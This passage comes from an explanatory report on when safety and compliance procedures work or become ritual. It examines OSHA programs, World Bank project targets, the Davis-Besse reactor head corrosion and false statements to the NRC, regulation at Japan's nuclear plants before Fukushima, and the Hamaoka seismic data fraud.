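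Levine also explains why a safety program can look successful even if it has no effect. OSHA runs a voluntary program whose members have injury rates far below their industry's average, but a low injury rate is a condition of joining. If 100 companies with average records adopt the program's methods and the methods have no effect, some companies will still have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those can join. The members will then have better records than other companies and better records than they had before adopting the methods.

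*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same budget by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted that a visit would reduce injuries most, instead of those with the worst past records.

### Choosing targets that are easy to meet

The studies so far test whether a given procedure works. *Why the “Results Agenda” Produces Few Results* (Buntaine, Buch and Parks, 2014) examines how people choose what others will judge them on. A later version appeared as *Aiming at the Wrong Targets* (2017). Donors had pressed the World Bank to set measurable targets for every project, and Bank staff negotiated the targets with the government that received the money. The researchers collected 826 targets from 250 projects meant to strengthen environmental agencies and sorted the targets into three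 kinds.

| Kind of target | Example | Achieved during the project | Still met in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form: something exists | Ghana's environmental agency has an office in every region | 76% | 97% |
| Activity: someone does something | Argentina regularly updates its forest inventory | 77% | 95% |
| Function: the result improves | Senegal's water company loses less of its water | 70% | 59% |

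Buntaine and colleagues assume that a government chooses a function target, such as cleaner rivers, over a form target, such as a new laboratory, only if its chance of success multiplied by the reward is higher. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of opening the laboratory, and donors would value cleaner rivers one and a half times as much. It should promise cleaner rivers only if it has more than a 60% chance of delivering them (0.9 / 1.5). A government too weak to have that chance will promise the laboratory instead.

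Countries without a good record on past World Bank projects, which most needed working agencies, were more likely to promise buildings and laws. The probability of choosing a function target was 21% for a typical country without a good record, compared with 44% for one with a good record. Governments with more income from natural resources, which depend less on aid, also chose function targets somewhat more often.

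This is good evidence that people pick shallow targets when deeper ones are risky, but weaker evidence that pressure to measure results caused a shift toward them. The pressure grew over the period, yet later projects were no less likely to choose function targets once the researchers accounted for other differences. Every project in the sample had to have measurable targets, so the researchers could not compare them with projects that had none.

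The figures on how long targets lasted also need care, because Buntaine and colleagues could find later information on only 347 of the 826 targets, and lapsed ones may have been harder to trace. A law can also stay in place without any effort, while a drought can undo years of work on a water supply. A form target may be a sensible first step, since a government that wants to reduce pollution needs a laboratory to measure it. The study did not follow whether the new laboratories led to cleaner rivers.

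### What separates the procedures that worked

Most of the successful procedures included a step that people already had good reason to think worked. Earlier trials had shown that giving antibiotics at the right time prevents infections, so the checklist only had to make sure that staff gave them on time. Responsible Care asked companies to set up programs and hire specialists, but did not require that any of this reduce emissions.

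Direct inspection of the work also mattered. Safety inspectors walk through the factory, while Responsible Care's members and Ontario's hospitals reported on themselves. Outside auditors help only if they can tell thorough companies from careless ones, and ISO 14001 certification did not separate the two. Inspectors could also order companies to fix the problems they found, a power the early Responsible Care program lacked in practice.

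Procedures also do more good where performance is poor. The federal inspections went to workplaces with several times the usual number of injuries, and the checklist saved lives most clearly in hospitals where more patients were dying. The same checklist or inspection might improve little in an organization that already does the job well. That would not make it a ritual, since it might still keep standards from slipping, but nobody could see that effect.

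These comparisons are suggestive at best because the programs differed in many ways at once. Nobody can say how much of Responsible Care's failure came from its vague goals and how much from its lack of outside checks.

### Harms too rare to compare

All of these studies depended on frequent, visible results. Counting results also helped people improve the procedures. The chemical industry changed Responsible Care after researchers compared its members' emissions with those of other companies, and a model for choosing where OSHA sends inspectors has to be trained on past injuries. A procedure for preventing something that nobody counts can't be corrected this way, so it could stay useless for longer.

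Even in a factory, some harms are hard to count. A worker who breathes solvent fumes may fall ill twenty years later, long after a five-year study has ended. A manager who expects an inspector to check the guardrails might pay for them by putting off better ventilation, as the inspector in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives up vigilance for paperwork. Compensation claims would then fall even if the workers were worse off in the end.

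Even a study as large as the federal lottery is too small to show whether inspections prevent very rare accidents. If each of its 13,251 workplaces had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe every year, we would expect about five catastrophes over four years without inspections. If inspectors visited half of the workplaces and halved the risk there, we would expect about 2.7 catastrophes in the uninspected half and 1.3 in the inspected half, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

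## Why did oversight miss the corrosion at Davis-Besse?

Regulators sometimes learn how close a plant came to catastrophe. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, found a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had consistently given the plant its best rating since April 2000.

### How the lid corroded

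Davis-Besse is a pressurized-water reactor, which means its cooling water is kept at high pressure, about 2,000 pounds per square inch, so that it can reach about 600 degrees Fahrenheit without boiling. The lid of the reactor vessel, called the vessel head, is a dome of carbon steel more than six inches thick. Control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction, passed through the head in 69 tubes called nozzles. The water also contains boric acid, which gives operators finer control of the reaction but can corrode carbon steel. A thin stainless steel liner therefore protects the inside of the head, but the outside has no liner.

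The nozzles can crack with age, and at Davis-Besse coolant leaked through a long crack in one of them. Engineers at the NRC and in the industry expected leaking coolant to flash into steam and leave dry crystals, which do little harm. Consultants to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained that some of the coolant probably stayed wet beneath the crystals and grew more corrosive as the water evaporated.

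According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the cavity reached the liner, which was less than a third of an inch thick. The liner held the pressure, although it was not designed to, but it bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had also failed. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

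Workers found the corrosion by accident while repairing a cracked nozzle. The nozzle tipped over, which it could not have done with solid steel around it.

### What the regulator could see

The plant's staff could inspect the head only by pushing a camera through small openings at the base of the structure around it. FirstEnergy, the company that ran the plant, put off improving access for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost. An engineer who inspected the head in 1996 noted that staff could not carry out every step of the plant's boric acid program. Staff left acid on the head after the 1996, 1998 and 2000 refuelings, and engineers wrote analyses to justify running the reactor anyway.

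Signs also appeared elsewhere in the building. Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers before 1998, but they cleaned acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the filters collected particles of rust. FirstEnergy made the cleaning a routine job. NRC inspectors mentioned the particles in 1999 but described them as a "distraction to plant personnel".

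In April 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process. It combines inspectors' findings with performance indicators that companies report themselves, such as safety equipment failures, unplanned power changes and coolant leakage. The NRC gives each result a color, from green for very low risk through white and yellow to red.

| What the NRC checked | What it concluded | What was happening |
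|---|---|---|
| Coolant leakage from unknown sources | Well below the limit of 1 gallon a minute | A nozzle leaking perhaps 0.025 gallons a minute was corroding the head |
| The plant's boric acid program | Acceptable in 1990; improvements adequate after a violation in 1999 | Staff did not properly inspect or clean the head in 1996, 1998 or 2000 |
| Overall performance | A good performer, then all green from 2000 | The head had been corroding for at least four years by 2002 |

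The leakage limit dated from 1973 and reflected what instruments of the time could measure. After a repair in 1999, leakage from unknown sources settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, up to four times the earlier level of about 0.06. The NRC did not pursue the increase because leakage was still so far below the limit. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only a fortieth of the limit, or about 36 gallons a day.

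The increase in measured leakage was a weak clue by itself. It was larger than the estimated leak from that nozzle, so most of it may have come from elsewhere, and the measurement could swing from day to day, even below zero. The leakage, coolers, filters and rust together were a much stronger clue. *Nuclear Engineering International* quotes FirstEnergy's admission that its staff had recognized each problem but "no collective significance was recognised".

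The new process made it harder to connect the signs of corrosion. Inspectors could now report only issues of more than minor significance, so the leakage disappeared from their reports. The NRC also dropped its inspection procedure for boric acid programs, which it had rarely used. Because the NRC rated Davis-Besse a good performer, it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions, which made it less likely that anyone would find evidence against the rating.

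The NRC also did not directly assess safety culture, meaning how much priority an organization gives to safety. Its commissioners had decided in 1998 to infer the quality of a plant's management from the plant's performance.

Some clues never reached anyone who could interpret them. A FirstEnergy official said he showed one of the NRC's resident inspectors, who are based at the plant, photographs of rust-colored acid on the head during the 2000 refueling. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant and would have assumed the company would clean the head before restarting. That assumption is close to what Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence.

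### The order that the NRC never issued

In early 2001, operators at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles instead of along them. Such a crack can break a nozzle off, and the pressure would then shoot it out, leaving a hole in the head. In August the NRC issued a bulletin asking the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. By November, ten of the twelve plants in the two highest-risk groups had inspected or agreed to do so. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's refueling at the end of March 2002.

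According to the NRC Inspector General's report *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), the head of the NRC's reactor office drafted an order in mid-November to shut the plant down. He wrote that he could not assure adequate protection of the public without the inspections. The NRC's lawyers saw no legal objection, and the draft went to the commissioners on November 21.

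A few days later an NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's nuclear president and asked whether the company could offer anything that would make the order unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, lower the coolant temperature from 605 to 598 degrees and have a dedicated operator ready to respond to an accident. When the NRC staff met on November 28, three of them voted to go ahead with the order. The manager who had called the meeting then held a second vote, only on whether a nozzle was likely to shoot out, or some other serious event to occur, before February 16. Everyone agreed that it was not, and the NRC accepted the offer.

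One NRC official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", because lowering the temperature by seven degrees for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. The NRC also learned afterward that the "dedicated" operator would have other duties. The staff kept no record of the meeting and did not document their reasons until a year later.

Two NRC habits made it harder to order a shutdown. Staff had chosen the December 31 deadline to give plants five months to prepare. When the commissioners' assistants asked why January 5 would be more dangerous, staff tried to defend the date instead of arguing that the plant needed an inspection soon. Many staff also wanted absolute proof of a violation before shutting a plant down, although the rules required only a lack of reasonable assurance that it was safe. All six similar reactors had cracked nozzles, but only an inspection could prove that Davis-Besse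 did too, and the plant had to shut down to be inspected.

### How large was the risk?

The NRC estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would break and cause a loss of coolant, and a 1 in 370 chance that this would damage the core. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year, roughly equal to the plant's estimated risk of core damage from all other causes. Under its guidance for license changes, the NRC would generally reject a change that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year. Officials defended the figure by saying the extra risk would last only seven weeks.

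GAO's consultants found that the calculation left out corrosion and gave no range of uncertainty. They thought the range would have been wide enough to make the estimate of questionable value. In its program for studying accident precursors, the NRC later put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000 over the year before the shutdown, counting the damaged head and faults in the emergency cooling system. This is roughly a hundred times the rate that the NRC had used in 2001. A plant with that risk still had a 99.4% chance of getting through the year without core damage, so seven uneventful weeks are almost no evidence that the delay was safe.

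### The criminal case

FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC between September and November 2001. One letter stated that staff had inspected the entire head in 1996. The engineer who reviewed and approved the letter had filmed that inspection, and the video showed that the camera could not reach the whole head. Another letter stated that staff had cleaned the head in 2000, although they had left large acid deposits on it. The company's risk calculation also relied on the 1996 inspection, and the same engineer assured its author that the description of the inspection was correct.

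The company agreed to pay $28 million, of which $23.65 million went to the Treasury and $4.35 million to community projects. In return, prosecutors agreed not to charge it if it kept to the terms. The NRC had fined it $5.45 million in 2005. The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reports that the company could not legally pass either sum on to its customers.

A grand jury also indicted two former employees and a former contractor. Juries convicted the employees and acquitted the contractor. A judge sentenced one of the employees to four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

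### Would honest reporting have been enough?

The false letters explain the delayed shutdown better than they explain the corrosion. The NRC's inspection team concluded that the head had been corroding for at least four years, so most of the damage probably occurred before anyone wrote to the NRC about the bulletin. If the letters had been accurate, the NRC would probably have insisted on a shutdown by December 31, and workers would have found the cavity about seven weeks earlier.

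FirstEnergy had an NRC-approved boric acid program, but its staff did not carry it out on the reactor vessel head. In spring 2000, work orders recorded a cleaning that staff had not completed. A full cleaning would probably have exposed the damage, because the corrosion had by then been under way for about two years or more. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, published in September 2002, concluded that the event was preventable.

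The case also contains means–ends decoupling, because the NRC honestly carried out several procedures that could not have revealed the cavity. It measured leakage against a limit that was forty times too high for this purpose. It used its bulletin to look for cracks that could break off a nozzle, and one NRC engineer admitted that corrosion of the head "was not on the radar screen". The staff's second vote was also about nozzles, and their answer was correct. Workers who inspected the nozzles found fewer and smaller cracks than the NRC had predicted, and only one of the 24 cracks ran around a nozzle.

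Even a plant that followed its boric acid program faithfully might have been in danger. According to the task force, tests had shown that leaking boric acid could corrode about four inches of steel a year. At that rate, a leak that began just after a refueling could corrode through a reactor head 6.6 inches thick before the next refueling two years later. The task force warned that good programs might not catch such a leak in time.

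In 1993 the NRC agreed with the industry that corrosion from a leaking nozzle was unlikely to become serious, because plants' inspections would find it first. But it never independently checked how well plants carried out those inspections. The NRC was therefore relying on work that Davis-Besse's staff were not doing.

Oversight missed the corrosion only partly because it was hidden. Anyone could have seen the hole if the head had been clean and the insulation out of the way. France required plants to remove the insulation and test the nozzles at every refueling, and plants there replaced their heads when tests found signs of cracking. Checking the condition of the head was expensive, and American rules did not require it.

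The answer to Wijen's question about stricter enforcement depends on which requirement is enforced. Strictly enforcing the leakage limit would have changed nothing, because the plant was within it, but strict enforcement of reactor head cleaning would probably have uncovered the cavity two years earlier, when it was smaller.

### Pressure to keep producing power

Commercial pressure helps explain both gaps. GAO reports that FirstEnergy's restart schedule determined how much acid staff could remove from the head, and the task force found that managers treated symptoms of problems to limit the effect on production. In 2001 the company estimated that a combined inspection and refueling would take 45 days if it started in January, compared with 34 days if it started at the end of March, and that replacement power would cost more in the January case.

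Whether the same pressure influenced the NRC is disputed. One of the agency's official goals was to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden". The Inspector General concluded that the NRC delayed the shutdown "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of shutting down early. The commissioners rejected this, and GAO found no records that could settle the matter.

Financial pressure alone can't explain the failure, since other plants also lost money when they shut down and most of the highest-risk ones inspected on time. The delays didn't save FirstEnergy money in the end either. The plant stayed closed for two years, which had cost about $640 million by March 2004, 19 times the two penalties combined. A manager who put off improving access to the head would have seen the savings at once but couldn't have known about this cost until the cavity appeared.

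### The regulator's defense

In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) replied to the Inspector General on behalf of all the commissioners, calling most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the bulletin had always allowed a plant to justify a later date, and that the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. He said the expert staff had agreed unanimously that the delay was safe as far as the nozzles were concerned, and that the inspection had proved them right. In his view, criticizing them for a cavity that nobody knew about was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". Meserve accepted only that the staff should have documented their decision sooner and made sure that they and FirstEnergy understood the safety measures the same way.

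This is a good defense of the November decision on the facts the staff had, and GAO did not necessarily question the decision either. It is weaker on what the staff could have known. A 1994 internal NRC memo had concluded that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength. The unanimous vote was also on a narrower question than whether the plant should keep running.

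The NRC also says in its defense that it has to rely on companies to tell it the truth. With two resident inspectors at most plants, it cannot check several thousand company reports a year at each one. That excuses the staff for believing the letters in 2001, but false letters did not cause the NRC to stop inspecting boric acid programs in 2000 or to leave the leakage limit unchanged.

### What changed afterward

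The NRC accepted 49 of its task force's 51 recommendations. From February 2003 it required much more thorough examinations of vessel heads. It also trained inspectors to recognize boric acid corrosion and told them to review all of a plant's reports on its condition and look for problems that had recurred over five years. GAO expected the new work to take at least 200 more inspection hours per reactor each year.

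By March 2004 the NRC had carried out fewer than half of the recommendations. GAO judged that severe corrosion of a vessel head was unlikely to happen again soon, but that the same weaknesses could lead to an unrelated failure. In earlier reviews of problems at other plants, the NRC had also criticized its own inspector training and information sharing, and it had no system for checking whether its reforms worked over the long term. GAO urged the NRC to assess safety culture and to write guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC rejected both, arguing that assessing safety culture would draw it into managing plants and that its shutdown guidance was already sufficient.

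The NRC later paid somewhat more attention to safety culture, and from 2006 its inspectors looked for weaknesses in it when they analyzed their findings. At Davis-Besse, the NRC required yearly outside assessments of safety culture for five years. After reviewing 20 independent assessments, it was satisfied in 2009 that FirstEnergy had dealt with the organizational problems. The NRC's judgment is fairly weak evidence that the problems were fixed, because it had also been satisfied with the plant before 2002.

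A better test came in 2010, when inspections during a refueling found cracked nozzles in the replacement head, which was made with the same type of alloy. This time the new inspections caught the hazard they were designed to find, before the leaks had seriously corroded the steel. But nozzle inspections can't show whether the NRC would notice a different hazard, which was GAO's remaining concern.

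## What did Japan's nuclear inspections check before Fukushima?

In August 2002, Japan's nuclear regulator disclosed that the country's largest utility had falsified inspection records. The government responded with more checks on how companies kept and followed their procedures. Nine years later, a tsunami flooded the utility's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

### The falsified records

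The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) gave the regulator a list of 29 apparently incorrect records of cracks, or signs of cracks, in the cores of 13 reactors at its three nuclear plants, according to The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002). TEPCO later explained that some inspectors' reports mentioned the cracks in the English version but not in the Japanese one. After an inspection in 1989, staff gave a false date for the discovery of cracks in a steam dryer and kept no record of welding three of them. A whistleblower who worked for a TEPCO consultant had told the ministry in mid-2000, but the ministry took no public action for two years, according to NS Energy.

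The regulator judged that the 29 cases posed no serious direct threat to safety, and the cracks played no part in the later accident. Japanese rules help explain why staff lied. They set no standard for how large a crack a working reactor could safely have, so equipment in effect had to be as good as new. Reporting a harmless crack could lead to a long shutdown.

The reforms of October 2003 filled that gap with standards for cracked equipment. They also made companies' voluntary inspections compulsory, created an organization to review how companies ran them, and raised the maximum corporate fine for serious violations a hundredfold, according to ATOMICA (2013), a Japanese online encyclopedia of nuclear energy. Companies had to include quality assurance in their safety programs, and inspectors had to confirm that they followed those programs, according to *Historical Development of the Governmental,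 Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body.

Older falsifications continued to surface. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* reports that TEPCO faked the test when an emergency cooling pump failed during a government inspection in 1992. Staff at Fukushima Daiichi also falsified leak tests on a reactor's containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material. The follow-up inspections of 2002 missed the full extent of the falsification.

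### What the inspectors examined

By 2011 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was carrying out many scheduled checks, which the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) describes in detail.

| Check | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly inspection | Whether the company followed its safety rules | Whether the plant could withstand a larger flood than its designers assumed |
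| Inspection at least every 13 months | Maintenance of equipment such as the shutdown, cooling and containment systems | The same question |
| Company's own safety review, every ten years | How the company ran the plant | The plant's design and new evidence on earthquakes and tsunamis |
| Reassessment requested in 2006 | Earthquakes and tsunamis | Nothing in principle, but TEPCO had not finished it by March 2011 |

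The 2003 reform made the ten-year review look stronger but weakened it. Before then, companies reviewed their plants voluntarily and sent the reports to the government. The reform made the reviews compulsory, but companies no longer had to submit the results. NISA's inspectors confirmed that each company had carried out its review adequately.

Thirty-two days before the tsunami, on February 7, 2011, NISA approved the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi for another ten years of operation, after a separate review of how it was aging.

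An IAEA review team criticized the inspection system in 2007. The law fixed the type and frequency of inspections and the periods when inspectors could enter a plant. Companies could not complete some tests until an inspector was present, so they planned the tests around the inspectors' calendars. In its 2015 report, the IAEA concluded that the rigid program had made it harder for NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, to identify new safety issues. Yotaro Hatamura, the engineer who chaired the government's investigation of the accident, concluded more generally in 2012 that people can build a system without sharing its purpose.

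The dates don't support blaming the paperwork for the accident, because the reactor's permit, which assumed a tsunami of at most 3.1 meters, and the rule on power failures were both older than the 2002 scandal. The reforms did not create these assumptions, though they may have used up time in which somebody could have questioned them. NISA's staff were also handicapped by changing jobs every two or three years and by working for an agency that belonged to the ministry responsible for energy supply, including nuclear power.

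### A long loss of power

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and its cooling systems need electricity. Fukushima Daiichi could draw power from the grid, from diesel generators if the grid failed, and from batteries for a few hours.

A 1990 design guide from the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, required plants to cope with only a short loss of alternating current from both the grid and the generators, in practice about 30 minutes. According to the guide's commentary, designers did not need to consider a long loss because workers could be expected to repair the power lines or the generators.

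The earthquake of March 11, 2011 cut the plant off from the grid. The generators started as intended, but the tsunami then flooded most of them, along with the switchgear and many of the batteries. The reactors that melted down had no outside power for more than a week. According to the IAEA, people in the industry knew before the accident that the batteries would last about four to six hours, and that core damage was likely if nobody restored power by then.

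The commission had reconsidered the rule in the early 1990s. A 2012 inquiry by Japan's parliament, the Diet, found that the commission had told the utilities they did not need to consider a long loss of power, and had then asked them to write the justification. The utilities were writing a safety argument for a decision already made, which is close to pure ritual.

A better rule on power loss might not have been enough. Since 1988 the United States had required plants to show how long they could manage without alternating current, but the required times were typically four or eight hours. The Diet's inquiry considered a later American measure more important. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US regulator ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion, so they bought portable pumps and power supplies. NISA knew of the order but did not pass it on to the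 utilities.

TEPCO had guidelines for severe accidents, but they did not cover several reactors losing power at once, and operators had never practiced for that. To that extent, the guidelines were what Clarke calls fantasy documents.

### The 2008 estimate

TEPCO reassessed the tsunami risk in 2002 with a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The company raised the plant's defenses to between 5.4 and 5.7 meters, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The method relied on past tsunamis, and there was no record of a large one starting off Fukushima.

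The same year, the government's earthquake research headquarters published a forecast that did not depend on where earlier tsunamis had started. It gave a 20% chance of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake within 30 years somewhere along the Japan Trench, the undersea fault zone off the northeast coast. In March 2008, TEPCO used this forecast to calculate a tsunami height of 15.7 meters at Fukushima Daiichi, according to a study by 失敗学会, Japan's Association for the Study of Failure. The plant's main buildings stood on ground 10 meters above sea level.

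TEPCO's nuclear managers discussed the result that summer and asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study whether to use the forecast. According to TEPCO's chronology, the reassessment NISA had requested in 2006 was under way, but the interim report covered only earthquakes and left tsunamis for the final report. NISA lacked the legal power to order upgrades when standards changed and could only request such reassessments. The guide it used contained no concrete criteria for tsunamis.

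TEPCO showed NISA the higher projections on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami. In *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (2012), an Associated Press report, a NISA official recalled a polite, perfunctory meeting of 30 or 40 minutes. The flood was close to those projections.

The risk of flooding was large by nuclear standards, though waiting must have seemed safe. The forecast 20% chance of an earthquake in 30 years is about 2% in three years, and only some of those earthquakes would have flooded Fukushima Daiichi. But even if only one in ten had, the chance of a flood would have been about 1 in 1,350 a year, several times the 1 in 10,000 often used as a limit for severe damage to a reactor core.

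The Japan Atomic Power Company, which ran the Tokai No. 2 plant farther south, took more precautions. It raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps after the local government published a higher tsunami estimate. The work was unfinished in March 2011, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators, but the other two kept the cooling system running.

### Where the inquiries disagree

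Three official inquiries, by the Diet's independent commission, the government's committee and the IAEA, agreed that TEPCO and the regulators had prepared too little for a large tsunami or a severe accident, but disagreed about why.

The Diet's commission, which reported in July 2012, called the accident man-made and blamed regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the agency that supervises it. It said the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. By this account, NISA lacked the will to act as much as it lacked the authority. The rule on power failures is the best evidence for capture, because the regulated companies wrote the regulator's reasons for it.

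The *Final Report on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* (2012), by the government's Investigation Committee, also found the preparations insufficient, but it put more weight on how people thought about risk. It found that they believed what suited them and paid little attention to dangers they considered improbable. The IAEA similarly describes a "basic assumption", shared by companies, regulators and the government, that Japanese plants were already safe. For example, NISA rejected proposals to change its emergency planning partly because it had already told the public that a major accident would not happen. This resembles the problem Meyer and Rowan describe, since reform would have meant admitting that the earlier assurance was wrong.

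These explanations could both be true, though they call for different remedies. A captured regulator needs independence, but even an independent regulator could share the industry's assumptions and need people who will question them.

The role of Japanese culture was more disputed. In the English edition of the Diet report, its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. Critics objected that this excused the individuals who had made the decisions. The IAEA stressed that its findings applied to every country, and the Davis-Besse case in the United States supports that view.

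The IAEA was more cautious than the Diet's commission about calling the accident foreseeable. It noted that Japanese scientists had not considered a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, and warned that accidents look more predictable afterward. But it reported that earthquakes that large had struck similar fault zones elsewhere in recent decades, and that TEPCO had put no interim protection in place while it studied its estimate. The Diet's commission could not rule out that the shaking had damaged safety equipment before the water arrived, whereas the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had affected the main safety features.

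### What the courts decided

In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled, by three justices to one, that the state did not owe damages to residents who had fled. The majority left open whether officials should have foreseen the tsunami. They reasoned that if the state had ordered TEPCO to act, the company would have built a seawall designed for the 2008 tsunami estimate, mostly protecting the south side of the site. The actual tsunami came from a much larger earthquake and would have flooded the site from the east anyway. The dissenting justice thought officials could have foreseen the danger and that making the buildings watertight would probably have prevented the accident.

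A month later the Tokyo District Court sided with shareholders who had sued TEPCO's former leaders, and ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The judges found the earthquake forecast reliable enough to act on and thought that TEPCO could have made key rooms watertight in time.

In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former vice presidents on charges of professional negligence. In June the Tokyo High Court overturned the 13 trillion yen award against the executives, holding that the forecast had not given them enough reason to expect such a tsunami.

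The rulings leave open whether waiting was prudent. The criminal case depended on whether the executives had a duty to stop the plant, a much more drastic step than sealing a door, and a conviction requires very strong proof. Even a warning too uncertain to make ignoring it a crime can justify an inexpensive precaution.

### Ritual, or a known risk put off?

Even if NISA's inspectors had carried out every scheduled check perfectly in 2010, the tsunami would have done the same damage. The inspections were therefore a case of means–ends decoupling for flooding, though they may well have prevented other accidents by catching worn equipment.

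The plant needed a decision from TEPCO as well as better inspections. The company already had an estimate that the sea could rise more than five meters above the ground around the reactors, but it sent the estimate for further study.

Cost was probably one reason. TEPCO expected a seawall to take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen, and it was already losing money because a 2007 earthquake had shut down its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. A TEPCO manager told prosecutors that executives backed away from the forecast once they saw how high the estimate was, because they feared the expense and a shutdown. Judges have disagreed about how far to trust that statement. TEPCO also had real scientific doubts, and asking an expert body for advice is normal. Those doubts could justify delaying a seawall, but they hardly justified doing nothing in the meantime.

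A seawall begun in 2008 would not have been ready by March 2011, but cheaper measures might have been, such as sealing rooms or moving spare generators and batteries uphill. One air-cooled generator on higher ground survived the flood and allowed workers to cool Units 5 and 6, two reactors that had been shut down for maintenance. This is the best evidence that a modest step could have helped, though nobody can be sure it would have saved the three reactors that melted down.

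Most of the failure therefore came from TEPCO's delay in dealing with a known risk. Ritual compliance made this easier, because the company could postpone its tsunami study for years and still pass every inspection. The failure to prepare for a long power loss was a purer case of ritual compliance, because a written rationale replaced an analysis.

### The new regulator

Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is independent of the energy ministry. The NRA's July 2013 rules require companies to protect plants against larger tsunamis and prepare for a long loss of power. The NRA can also apply new standards to old plants, and companies are again required to submit their safety reviews.

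The inspections took longer to change. In January 2016 an IAEA team praised the new regulator's independence and transparency, but urged the regulator to improve its inspectors' skills and the government to make on-site checks more flexible, according to Claims Journal (2016). A new system began in April 2020. Inspectors can now choose where and when to inspect, and concentrate on what matters most for safety. They grade their findings by color, as in the American process that had rated Davis-Besse green.

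In its assessment of the first year of the new inspections, the Nuclear Regulation Authority singled out Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. An employee had used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room, and the plant had left broken intruder detectors without adequate substitutes. The regulator barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there until the end of 2023. This suggests the new inspections can have consequences, although broken detectors are much easier to find than mistaken assumptions about tsunamis.

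### The Hamaoka earthquake data

A company that wants to run a nuclear plant calculates the earthquake assumptions it submits to the regulator. Chubu Electric Power Company applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a stretch of coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. In January 2026 the company admitted that its staff might have deliberately chosen favorable data.

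Chubu told the NRA that it generated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chose the one closest to the average as representative. But according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), staff picked the wave they wanted and then chose 19 others that made it look average. Outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices in at least 208. They could not judge the other 17 because too few records remained.

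Suppose honest calculations give peak shaking between 600 and 1,400 units, with an average of 1,000. A company that would rather design for 800 can choose a wave of 800 and search for 19 others that average about 800. A reviewer who receives the 20 waves can check the arithmetic and correctly confirm that the representative wave is closest to the average, but she can't learn from this how strongly the plant might shake. To catch the trick, she would have to see every wave the company had calculated, or choose the conditions herself and run the calculation again.

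The manipulation began by about 2012, so it overlapped with almost the whole life of the new regulator. The committee found that staff had felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart, and that managers had dismissed whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). TEPCO had calculated its 2008 estimate honestly and then set it aside, whereas staff at Hamaoka committed fraud by altering the estimate itself, so neither the regulator nor Chubu's own engineers had a sound figure to act on. The plant has been shut since 2011, so the public faced much less danger than if it had restarted.

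Chubu withdrew its applications in September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. The regulator's staff have since rated the violation at the most serious of four levels, according to Japanese media reports cited in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (张, 2026). Observers expect a penalty before the end of the year. Chubu submitted an improvement plan in late November.

The company has promised to change its mindset, culture and oversight. TEPCO promised stricter internal audits and a reformed corporate culture in 2002, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The same year, Chubu confirmed that it had given regulators incomplete inspection results for two Hamaoka reactors, according to Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*. Chubu had left out eight cracks at Hamaoka 3, one of the two reactors it later tried to restart.

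## What did banks' internal risk models measure before 2008?

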